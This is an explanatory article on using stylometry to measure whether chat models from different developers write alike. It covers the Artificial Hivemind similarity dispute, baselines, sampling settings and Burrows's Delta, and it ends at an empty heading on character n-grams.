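# Measuring whether chat models from different developers write alike

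## What it means for chat models to write alike

A chat model is a language model that answers written requests in ordinary prose. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. People who use several of them often remark that the answers sound alike, with the same stock phrases, even tone and bulleted lists. Researchers can test that impression with stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style. Scholars developed stylometry mainly to identify who wrote a text, and they now also apply it to text generated by language models.

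Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same requests to five chat models from 2024 and printed some of the replies in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. One request asked whether polar bears could migrate to new habitats if the Arctic changed too drastically. Three of the replies follow.

| Model | Opening words | Layout | Closing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | "Polar bears are highly specialized animals" | Five numbered points with bold headings | "In conclusion, while polar bears might be able to", then a sentence on conservation efforts |
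| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | "Polar bears are highly specialized for life in the Arctic" | Six numbered points with bold headings | "In summary, while polar bears have some capacity", then a sentence on conservation efforts |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | "Polar bears have limited ability to migrate" | One paragraph of fewer than a hundred words | "Their survival is closely tied to maintaining Arctic sea ice habitat" |

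The replies from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could pass for two drafts by one writer. Claude's looks different on the page, but it also calls the bears "highly specialized", as do the replies from Gemini and xAI's Grok. All three replies in the table also share a register, the variety of language used in a situation such as conversation, news or academic prose. They are written like a reference work, in impersonal and cautious language with no "I" and no jokes.

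Some of this likeness comes from the question, since almost anyone who answers it will mention sea ice and seals. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that answers to one prompt share a language, a topic and an approximate length even if they have no style in common. Researchers therefore need a matched baseline, a comparison set with the same prompt, length and genre, before they can call a resemblance large.

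### How a chat model gets its style

Developers build a chat model in three stages, and the style of the finished product depends on all of them.

In pretraining, a neural network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right token more probable. The resulting base model continues a text in roughly the style of its opening, so it has about as many styles as its training data. When Sun and colleagues gave Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B the first lines of a press release about sepsis, it continued the press release with a named doctor, a count of patients and a promising result for a diabetes drug.

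Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of requests paired with example answers. People write some of the examples, and other chat models generate many. The model then answers nearly every request in whatever style the examples share.

Preference tuning comes last. Raters, who may be people or AI systems, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic version, the developer trains a reward model on those choices to score new answers, then uses reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards higher scores. Direct methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation) skip the reward model and train the chat model on the pairs themselves. Both approaches can amplify a slight preference. If raters prefer the answer with headings 55 times in 100, the tuned model may end up using headings in almost all its answers,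 rather than 55% of them, because training keeps pushing it towards the favoured option.

Fully tuned models from different developers give similar replies when asked for tips on winning business by word of mouth. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, both give a long numbered list and close with a sentence that begins "By implementing these tactics, you can build a strong referral network". GPT-4o's closing sentence also starts with "By implementing these tactics".

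Finished replies don't show which training stage produced such a habit. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, looked for the stage in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two open projects that publish a copy of the model after every stage. Each model's characteristic ways of opening, closing and formatting an answer emerged during SFT. Later tuning widened some of the differences between the two models and narrowed others. The Allen Institute for AI ran both projects, so the pattern may be partly due to its methods.

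### What stylometry was built for

Stylometry grew out of disputes about authorship. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a study of twelve Federalist essays that historians had attributed sometimes to Alexander Hamilton and sometimes to James Madison. The two men defended the same constitution in similar prose, but Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison hardly ever used it. From counts of such words, Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison probably wrote the twelve essays.

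Small habits identify writers better than striking ones. Topic words change with the subject, and an imitator can copy a favourite phrase. Function words, the common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but", occur in every sentence whatever the subject, and writers choose them with little attention. A page contains a couple of hundred of them, so a consistent preference is soon distinguishable from chance. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) lists other features researchers count, including character frequencies, parts of speech, punctuation and richness of vocabulary. It also surveys uses of authorship attribution, from detecting fake product reviews to investigating murders disguised as suicides.

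Linguists call one person's way of using language an idiolect. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, a linguist looks for idiolects in hundreds of short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. "High blood sugar" occurs 158 times in Gemini's texts and 25 times in ChatGPT's. "Blood glucose levels", frequent in ChatGPT's texts, occurs once in Gemini's. Burrows's Delta, a distance computed from the frequencies of common words, also separates the two sets. The linguist had first noticed that ChatGPT's essays shared one voice, while the human essays beside them had many. Any comparison of chat models with people has this imbalance, because it compares thousands of texts by one author with texts by many different people.

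### Three meanings of convergence

Researchers who write that chat models "converge" may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs different evidence.

- A shared shift means that several models depart from human writing in the same direction. Only a comparison with human texts can establish it.
- A small between-model distance means that the texts of two models differ little on some measure when both answer the same prompts. To show that the distance is shrinking, a researcher needs models from at least two dates.
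- Low separability means that a classifier, a program trained to guess which model wrote a text, does little better than chance.

To distinguish the claims, suppose every author is a point on a sheet of paper, and authors with similar writing habits are close together. The point h is a human author, and A and B are two chat models.

```
     h     h
  h     h     h                                  A
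     h     h     h                               B
  h     h     h
```

A and B have moved away from the human cloud in the same direction and lie close together, so they have a shared shift and a small between-model distance. Whether a classifier can tell A from B depends on how far each model's texts scatter around its point, which the sheet does not show.

Let *d* be the distance between A and B, and let each model's texts scatter around its point in a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The best classifier then draws a line halfway between the points. Its accuracy is Φ(*d*/2*s*), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Suppose A and B are one unit apart and each is six units from the centre of the human cloud. If *s* is 0.2, the classifier is right 99.4% of the time, even though each model is six times as far from the average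 person as from the other model. If *s* is 1, its accuracy falls to 69%. Accuracy drops to 50%, the level of chance, only when the two points coincide.

Under the formula, models can become more alike and still become easier to tell apart. With the distance *d* at 1 and the scatter *s* at 0.5, accuracy is 84%. If the distance halves and the scatter falls to 0.1, accuracy rises to 99.4%. Careful studies therefore report both the distance between models and the within-model distance, which is the difference between one model's repeated answers to the same prompt. Real texts also have hundreds of measurable features, compared with two on the sheet, and many slight differences together can reliably identify a model.

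Replies to people in distress are an example of a shared shift away from human writing. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares how three chat models and human writers with a background in psychology answered 101 Reddit posts. Between 88 and 92% of the models' answers, and 61% of the human ones, restate the problem and validate the feeling, then give advice or information. The writer's own experience appears in 17% of the human answers and in none of the models' answers. The researchers derived the sequence from these same answers, which makes it appear to fit better than it otherwise would, but a fuller version still matched 60 to 83% of answers from newer models and to other posts. A single reply that follows the basic sequence is ordinary for a person, since most of the human answers do so too, but the models repeat it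 much more consistently.

Models can share a shift of this sort and still differ recognisably. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identifies the developer of 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

Even extreme agreement among models is hard to interpret without human texts for comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time and goes back to Heraclitus, so the models may have lost variety or may be imitating people faithfully, and the result fits both explanations equally well. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compared 105 models with human norms. Asked to name one member of a category, such as a tree or a tool, the models gave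 more concentrated answers than people did in 18 of 20 categories. Both experiments concern what models say, and models that agree on the river could still write about it in quite different sentences.

Claims about change over time also depend on what is measured. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that different developers' models are growing closer on creative tasks. It compares embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers and mostly reflect topic and meaning. Qiu and colleagues find the same trend with that measure, but most of their other measures show models moving apart. The two results are compatible because the measures capture different aspects of the text.

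### The assumption of independence

If chat models from rival companies were trained independently, a shared habit would suggest that something outside any one company, perhaps the English language or readers' general tastes, draws them all towards the same style. Independence also matters because people sometimes consult several models for a second opinion. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, warn that such a group may add little variety if its members share training and alignment.

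The assumption is doubtful for several reasons. Sun and colleagues note that large language models use the same basic network design, learn by the same next-token prediction and draw on overlapping sources, such as Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), Wikipedia and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Their sepsis example is slight evidence of this overlap. The printed prompt names no university, yet the base models from Meta and the French company Mistral both went on to describe research at Washington University School of Medicine. Similar press releases in the two sets of training data would explain the match, but a single pair of samples could also match by chance.

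Raters are another possible link between models. Developers can hire the same contracting firms, give raters similar guidelines, or use the same public preference datasets. The same people's tastes would then shape competing products.

Models can also learn from each other's output. In distillation, a developer deliberately trains one model on text from another. This can also happen unintentionally, because newer base models are trained on web pages, which now contain a good deal of text from older chatbots. Desai and colleagues found that their detecting models usually misclassified Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models as GPT. They suggest distillation as a possible reason.

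A single shared phrase rarely shows why two models write alike. Jiang and colleagues asked models for a short description of a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". The word "bold" was already in the request. "Elevate your" could come from advertising copy that both models saw in pretraining, from raters who liked that style, or from GPT text in DeepSeek's training data. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and contamination by synthetic text as possible explanations, but they leave the cause open because the companies do not disclose how they train their models.

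Larger patterns can better distinguish the explanations. If shared web data is responsible, models should already resemble one another before any tuning, although chatbot text on the web makes this test less clear. If shared raters are responsible, the resemblance should grow during preference tuning. Distillation should make a student model more like its teacher without making it much more like other models. Researchers can compare training stages only where a developer publishes the intermediate versions of a model, and the developers of the most widely used chat models do not.

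## Collecting comparable text and choosing a baseline

To compare the writing of chat models, a researcher has to decide which requests to send, how often to send each one, at what settings, and to which versions of which models. The researcher also has to choose other texts to compare the answers with. These decisions can change the result more than the choice of formula does. For example, in the dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind", Jiang and colleagues' name for the sameness they found across models, both sides used the same embedding model and some of the same texts but reached different conclusions.

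### The Artificial Hivemind measurements

Jiang and colleagues took their requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They kept English requests of 15 to 200 characters and used GPT-4o to separate those with one right answer from the open-ended ones, which have many and numbered about 26,000. The main experiments used 100 of the open-ended requests, including requests to introduce an invented religion and to say what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Each model answered every request 50 times.

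The researchers embedded each answer with a model from OpenAI. For two answers with embeddings *x* and *y*, they computed the cosine similarity, *x*·*y* / (|*x*||*y*|), which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's qwen-max, and 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Repeated answers from a single model were usually even more similar, with an average above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

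The best-known figure in Jiang and colleagues' paper plots 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models, as dots on a plane. They wrote that the responses "form just two primary clusters", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". As a baseline for the similarity scores, they reported that randomly paired answers from the whole collection score between 0.1 and 0.2.

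### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Random pairs are a weak baseline. A blurb for a religion and a paragraph about oxygen share no topic or vocabulary, so they would score low whoever wrote them. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the calculation on answers from 43 of the original models, pairs that answered different requests had a median similarity of 0.11. Two answers on the same subject would score far above that, even if different writers wrote them.

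They therefore built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways. For 50 requests, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and each group counted as a different idea. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers each and assigned every answer one core idea. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Jiang and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 was passed by 32% of the pairs from the first method and 20% from the second.

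| Pair of answers | Cosine similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 (medians) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 (averages for pairs of models) | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same request, same model | Average above 0.8 in 79% of cases | Jiang and colleagues |

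The rows come from different sets of models and requests, so small differences between them mean little. But the least similar pairs of models are roughly as different as two answers with different ideas. Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 comes from answering the same question.

Some of the effect remains under the stricter baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-request pairs exceed 0.8, which is 1.9 or 3.1 times the share among different-idea pairs, depending on how one identifies ideas. These ratios are approximate because the 61.2% comes from repeated answers by the same model under an unusual sampling method, while the different-idea pairs come from the pooled answers of many models. A model's answers resemble each other more than they resemble other models' answers, so part of the gap may be repetition within models.

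Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter baseline also has a weakness, because all its texts come from chat models. If every model writes in the same register, texts that use the river metaphor will resemble texts that use the thief metaphor more closely. That raises the baseline, so comparisons against it understate how alike the models write.

Comparing answers to different requests shows how much style contributes to embedding similarity. Pairs by the same model scored 0.111, and pairs by different models scored 0.109. Two texts by one model share a style, so embedding similarity barely detects authorship when the topics differ, which makes it a poor measure for stylometry. It is only moderately good at comparing ideas. Given one pair that expresses the same idea and one that does not, cosine similarity ranks them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

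Jiang and colleagues similarly concede in their paper's limitations that embedding similarity may not capture the full range of creative variation, and that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple.

### Two clusters or one river

The figure showing the two clusters uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and plots only the top two. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these two directions account for only 18 to 19% of the variation in the data from the 43 original models, so answers that overlap in the figure may be far apart in other directions.

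They also collected new metaphors from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with 50 answers per model on each of 12 topics fixed in advance. Three clustering algorithms, applied in many more than two dimensions, found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic. The same algorithms found 42, 5 and 4 clusters in the original models' metaphors about time. This range is good evidence against there being exactly two clusters, although deliberately coarse settings do return two. It doesn't show how many ideas there are, because one algorithm may split a single idea by its phrasing while another merges several ideas.

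Reading the answers gives a clearer result. Claude Fable 5 recorded what each metaphor compared time to, counting every image when an answer used several. In the new collection, 80.5% of the answers used a river, and the weaver came fourth with 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. For the original models, the figures were 90.2% for a river and only 3.3% for any kind of weaving. The two-cluster description was wrong, and the models look more uniform than it suggested because the supposed second cluster hardly exists.

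Time was also a favourable topic for finding repetition. Of the 12 topics, it produced the most repetitive answers within each model and the third most repetitive across all models. Food metaphors were the most varied on both measures, so a study that used food as its example would have given readers a different impression of the same models.

### Human answers to the same task

Neither side of the dispute has human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some through a crowdsourcing service and abandoned the attempt, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did obtain a human comparison, by giving people and chat models three psychological tests of creativity:

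- In the Alternative Uses Task, participants list uses for a common object such as a fork or a pair of pants.
- In Forward Flow, they start from a word such as "snow" and write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before.
- In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

Wenger and Kenett wanted to know whether models produce the same ideas, so they chose these tests over short stories. A list leaves little room for style, which limits the effect of shared habits of phrasing on the results. They removed punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), embedded each participant's list as one string, and calculated the distance between two lists as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For the main comparison, they used seven models from seven developers so that related models wouldn't inflate the measured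 similarity.

| Task | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On every task, the models' lists were more alike than the people's lists, although individual models scored about as well as individual people for originality. Because the people faced nearly the same tasks, this is better evidence of a shared tendency among the models than a high similarity score alone. The published version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reaches the same conclusion.

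The instructions did not match perfectly, since they asked people for "creative uses" of an object and the models only for "uses". In another experiment, Wenger and Kenett told the models to be creative assistants and think outside the box, which raised the average distance from 0.459 to 0.503. When they also asked for bold answers and promised $200 for the top score, it rose to 0.576. The missing word may therefore explain some of the gap, but even with the strongest encouragement, the models stayed well below the human figure of 0.738.

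The reported p-values, some with dozens of zeros after the decimal point, overstate the certainty of the results. The statistical test treats every pair of models as independent evidence, but the seven models form only 21 pairs per task and each model belongs to six of them, so one unusual model can shift six distances at once. The differences are large enough to take seriously without the p-values, but seven models are a small sample of the chat models available.

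Wenger and Kenett also had to make sure that their human answers came from people. They recruited 114 participants online and removed 12 who finished in under five minutes or failed attention checks. For a second comparison, they used answers that other researchers had gathered in person before chatbots were common. These older answers were somewhat more varied on the uses task and less varied on the other two, so the new participants' answers were not unusually varied overall. However, developers may have included older text in their training data, and a model trained on those answers can resemble people for that reason.

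This design would need to change for a study of style. Wenger and Kenett deliberately removed stop words, which include most function words, the features that authorship research relies on. A stylistic baseline needs continuous human prose that answers the same requests at a similar length and in the same genre. It also needs several texts per writer, because with one text each, a researcher can't tell whether two people differ in style or just happened to write differently that day.

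### Repeated answers

The same problem arises with models. If GPT-4o and Claude each write one metaphor and the two differ, the cause may be the models or the chance involved in sampling words. Repeated answers to each request separate the two. Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed the method from ecology, where a forest can be diverse because every plot contains many species or because each plot contains a different one. Their measure is Rao's quadratic entropy, *Q*, the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs in a collection. If each model contributes the same number of answers, the total splits exactly:

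*Q*(all answers) = *Q*(within models) + *Q*(between models)

Averaged over the 12 topics, the total was 0.341, of which 0.191 was within models and 0.150, or 44%, was between models. The part between models would be close to zero if the models were interchangeable. By this measure, asking all 15 models therefore gives considerably more variety than asking one model repeatedly. The same figures imply an average similarity of about 0.81 for two answers by the same model and 0.65 for two answers by different models. The 0.65 figure is below Jiang and colleagues' range, but it covers only metaphors and mostly newer models.

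Other researchers use the same principle without the decomposition. Qiu and colleagues, for example, compare the distances between models with the distances within each model. They do this separately for each of 279 requests, with at least 30 valid answers per model.

Jiang and colleagues also used their repeated answers to test whether models are distinguishable. For each request, they pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, picked the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. If each model's answers were more like one another than like other models' answers, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about eight, which the researchers took as a sign of strong convergence.

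As a second reference point for the count of eight, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the count expected if the models' answers mixed completely. In a random draw of 50 from the 1,250 answers, each model has a probability of about 0.125 of being missing, so the expected number of models is 25 × 0.875, or 21.9. Eight is nearer to complete separation than to complete mixing. However, 21.9 is only a guide, because a set of the most similar answers is not a random draw. No one has measured the count for 25 human writers.

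### Sampling settings

The variety in repeated answers depends on how the software picks each token. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature setting *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most likely tokens, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. Another common setting, top-p, limits the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level.

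The main Hivemind experiments and the replication used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, except that Schaeffer and colleagues set only the temperature for the six Claude models, because Anthropic advises against setting both. Those models could still pick the least likely tokens, which may have made them look slightly more varied than the others. Models with identical settings can still differ in how much their output varies, because a model that puts 99% of its probability on one word will nearly always write that word at a temperature of 1.

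*Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett tried raising the temperature to make models more diverse for the published version of their study. The answers became more varied, but they soon turned into gibberish that no longer fulfilled the task. Distance between texts is a useful measure of variety only if the texts are acceptable answers, so a study has to check for nonsense before measuring it.

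Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which discards any token much less probable than the most likely one. This unusual method produced the 61.2% figure. Because similarity stayed high, they argued that developers need to fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity from it. If min-p doesn't add variety, testing it gives little evidence about whether other settings or prompts could.

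### Requests and system prompts

Rewording the request changes the measurements. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, and all five produced answers with more varied embeddings on most of their measures. One of the most effective began by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so much of the extra variety may be in the wording.

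*IDEAFix* (2026) describes a similar limit. Certain briefs, keywords and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still proposed similar things, mostly digital and technological products.

Small differences in prompt wording can go unnoticed. Jiang and colleagues' main text gives one request as "Write a metaphor about time", but their released file has "involving time". Schaeffer and colleagues ran both versions on 13 models and found that "involving" produced slightly more variety across the whole pool but little change within each model. The effect was small, but it would be a problem in a study that used one wording for people and another for models.

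A system prompt, an instruction that the software places before the user's request, can have the same effect without appearing in the conversation. Consumer apps often include a long one about tone and formatting. If a researcher copies answers from two apps, the comparison mixes the models' habits with their developers' instructions. Using the developers' programming interfaces lets the researcher set one system prompt for all models. Wenger and Kenett used "You are a helpful assistant". When they instead told the models to be bland and unoriginal, the average distance between answers rose from 0.459 to 0.492 instead of falling, so even the direction of a prompt's effect is hard to guess.

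The requests must also leave room for different answers. Jiang and colleagues had three people judge each of their 100 requests. A majority considered 89 open-ended, but in about 19% of the individual judgements, the person thought the request had fewer than three reasonable answers. Models can hardly avoid agreeing on a request like that. Responses from the same model were slightly more similar for the less open requests (0.84) than for the more open ones (0.80). The small difference suggests that narrow requests are not the main source of the repetition.

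### Length and layout

Long answers can look more alike than short ones just because they contain more words that could match. Wenger and Kenett's first prompt for the uses task made the models wordier than people. When they rewrote it so that the lengths roughly agreed, the average distance between models rose from 0.427 to 0.459. They then kept only one-word uses, such as "doorstop", from both groups, and the distances became 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The models were still closer together than the people were, but the gap had shrunk from 0.279 to 0.142.

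Wenger and Kenett conclude that the form of the answers has only a small effect. Under the strictest control of form, which drops the longer uses, the gap they found remains but is about half its original size. This suggests that form may matter more than they conclude, although dropping those uses also removes some of the ideas.

Differences in length are a particular problem in stylometry because they can distort comparisons of style. Vocabulary richness, often measured as the number of different words divided by the total number, falls as a text grows because writers repeat words. A model that writes 400 words will score lower than one that writes 100, even if they choose words in the same way. Researchers can ask for a fixed length, but some models follow such requests better than others. Researchers can also compare equal stretches of text, but cutting every answer off at 100 words removes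 the endings, where stock phrases such as "In conclusion" occur. Taking stretches from the beginning, middle and end avoids this.

The researcher also has to decide whether to keep formatting. Chat models often format their answers in markdown, a notation in which asterisks make text bold and hash signs mark headings. These symbols can dominate a count of characters or punctuation, but removing them also removes a real feature of how a model writes. Measuring the text with and without the symbols shows how much of a difference between models is due to formatting.

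Differences in how models present their answers can also look like differences in their ideas. In the replication, 132 of the 750 answers counted as time metaphors were menus of several metaphors for the user to choose from. They came from five of the 15 models, none of them OpenAI's. Most of the rarer images for time occur only in these menus. When Schaeffer and colleagues excluded the menus, the river's share rose to 85.1%. Their "effective number" of images, which would be 2 if two images were equally common, fell from 6.23 to 1.86.

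### Model versions

Developers update chat models and withdraw old ones, sometimes in the middle of a study. Two of the 15 models studied by Schaeffer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, became unavailable between two rounds of data collection, so they could compare "about" and "involving" on only the remaining 13. They had recorded the exact identifier of every model, so they knew which ones had produced the responses. A name such as "ChatGPT" is not enough to identify a model, because the model behind it changes.

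New versions also complicate replication. Most of the 15 models Schaeffer and colleagues tested were newer than those in the original Hivemind study, so any disagreement between the studies could have come from improvements in the models. They therefore repeated their analysis on the original answers. They also found an average similarity within models of 0.805, in line with the original result, so newer models had not become noticeably less repetitive on this measure.

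The choice of versions also affects how independent the models are. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", that two models produced word for word. Both models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the match is weak evidence of convergence between companies. Evidence is mixed on how much more alike related models are. In their 2025 experiments, Wenger and Kenett found almost the same average distance among five Llama models (0.441) as among unrelated models (0.445), but they had too few models to detect a modest difference. Dolan reports that in the published study, models from the same company were more alike. Until larger comparisons resolve the question, it is safer to analyse pairs from the same company separately.

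### A checklist for a sound design

- Fix the requests before collecting any answers. Cover many topics and genres, and have people confirm that each request allows several good answers.
- Send every model the same wording and system prompt through a programming interface.
- Collect at least 30 answers per model and request, and report distances within models beside those between them.
- Record the sampling settings, the date and the full model identifier, and save the unedited answers.
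- Compare stretches of equal length, with and without markdown.
- Obtain human texts written to the same instructions, with several texts per writer and some evidence that a person wrote them.
- Calculate uncertainty by resampling whole models and whole requests, because pairs of answers are not independent.

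## Comparing word and phrase frequencies

The oldest stylometric method is counting words. It suits chat models well because researchers can see which words produced a result, whereas the individual numbers in an embedding have no obvious meaning. Some researchers measure the distance between two texts by comparing how often each uses very common words such as "the" and "but". Others list the words and phrases, such as "flickered", that each model uses far more often than people do.

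### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows proposed the best-known distance in *'Delta'* (2002). The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the most common words in a reference corpus, a collection of texts by many writers. The list may contain a hundred words or several thousand.
2. Calculate how often each word occurs in each text, for example per 1,000 words.
3. Turn each rate into a z-score by subtracting the word's average rate in the reference corpus and dividing by its standard deviation there. A z-score of −2 means that the text uses the word two standard deviations less than average.
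4. For each word, find the difference between the two texts' z-scores and ignore the sign. Delta is the average of these differences.

Standardising the rates in step 3 stops a few words from dominating. Without it, a small relative change in the use of "the" would outweigh a large one in the use of "but", because "the" is so much more frequent. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, found that without standardisation, words below about the hundredth place in the list have almost no effect.

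For *n* words with rates *f* and standard deviations σ, the formula is:

Δ(A, B) = (1/*n*) Σ |*f*ᵢ(A) − *f*ᵢ(B)| / σᵢ

The average rates cancel out in the formula because both z-scores subtract the same average, as Stein and Argamon point out in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*. Once a researcher has chosen the words, the reference corpus affects the distance between two texts only through its standard deviations.

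Stein and Argamon also show that choosing the author with the smallest Delta amounts to choosing the most probable author if each word's rate varies independently and follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. Word rates in real text don't vary independently, so this is an approximation. The method also assumes that different authors' rates vary in similar ways, which is why Stein and Argamon recommend comparing only documents of the same well-defined type.

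Some researchers, including Evert and colleagues, add up the differences instead of averaging them. This doesn't affect which texts are closest, but a sum over 150 words is 150 times as large as the average, so published values are not always comparable.

### An example with two models

Suppose a researcher counts how often three words appear in texts by many people and by two chat models, A and B. The rates below are invented and given per 1,000 words.

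| Word | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model A | Model B | z-score of A | z-score of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 60 | 8 | 68 | 64 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "I" | 20 | 10 | 5 | 8 | −1.5 | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| "but" | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Delta between the models is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.43. The distance from the human mean is 1.5 for A and 1.07 for B.

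To interpret these numbers, the researcher needs to know how much people differ from each other. If human rates follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen authors differ by 2/√π standard deviations per word on average, so their expected Delta is about 1.13. The two models are less than half that far apart. The distances from the human mean need a different comparison, because the mean is not a real author. A random person is about 0.80 from the mean on average, so B is a third further from it than a typical person, and A is nearly twice as far. In this example, the models share a shift away from the human mean and differ little from each other.

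Now suppose the researcher has no human texts and standardises the rates using texts from a pool of chat models. Models vary less than people, so the standard deviations might be 2 for "the", 1.5 for "I" and 0.25 for "but". The differences between A and B are still 4, 3 and 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 words, but each now equals two standard deviations. Delta rises from 0.43 to 2.0, although the texts from A and B are the same as before.

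Whether the models look alike therefore depends on the reference corpus. Delta measures the difference between the models relative to the differences between people if the standard deviations come from human writing, or relative to the differences between other models if they come from a models-only pool. Both comparisons can be useful, but a models-only pool can't show that models in general write alike, because standardisation sets the expected distance between two random members of the pool at about 1.13, however similar they all are.

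### Cosine Delta

Cosine Delta, a later variant, represents a text's z-scores as an arrow that starts at the average of the reference corpus. The distance between two texts is the angle between their arrows. The formula for the cosine of this angle is the same as for embedding similarity, with z-scores in place of embeddings.

The angle depends only on the pattern of words that each text uses more or less than usual, not on how far the text is from the average. In the example, the arrows are (1, −1.5, −2) for A and (0.5, −1.2, −1.5) for B. Their cosine is 0.99, which is an angle of about 7 degrees, whereas two unrelated arrows would be 90 degrees apart on average. Because the arrows start from average human writing, the small angle means that the models depart from it in almost the same direction. Cosine Delta with a human reference corpus therefore directly measures how far models share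 the same shift away from human writing.

The average of the reference corpus doesn't cancel out in this version. If the researcher used a models-only pool whose average was exactly halfway between A and B, the two arrows would point in opposite directions, 180 degrees apart.

Evert and colleagues compared the variants on three collections of novels, in English, French and German. Each collection had three novels by each of 25 authors. For each collection, an algorithm sorted the 75 novels into 25 groups by distance, and the researchers scored how well the groups matched the authors. Cosine Delta gave the best results however many words were compared, and was still accurate with 10,000. Burrows's version became much less accurate above 5,000 words, as did Quadratic Delta, which squares the differences and gives unusual words more influence.

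Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, traced the improvement to ignoring the length of the arrows. They concluded that an author's identity lies mainly in the pattern of deviations across many words, and less in their size. For measuring convergence, size matters too. If one model has a mild form of another's habits, the angle between them may be close to zero even though readers can easily tell them apart. Reporting both versions of Delta is therefore useful.

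The length of the word list also affects what Delta measures. In Evert and colleagues' English novels, the words ranked 901 to 905 are "gold", "Robert", "sky", "couldn" and "honest", so a list of a thousand words includes names and words related to a book's subject. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, tested function words and content words separately. They trained a separate small language model on each of eight novelists and matched each unseen book to the model that predicted it best. They identified every author when they used complete texts. The models reliably learned the patterns of five authors from function words alone and six from content words alone.

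Content words help to identify authors, but this may be partly because authors write about different subjects. When chat models answer the same requests, differences in content words are more likely to reflect each model's preferences.

### Character n-grams

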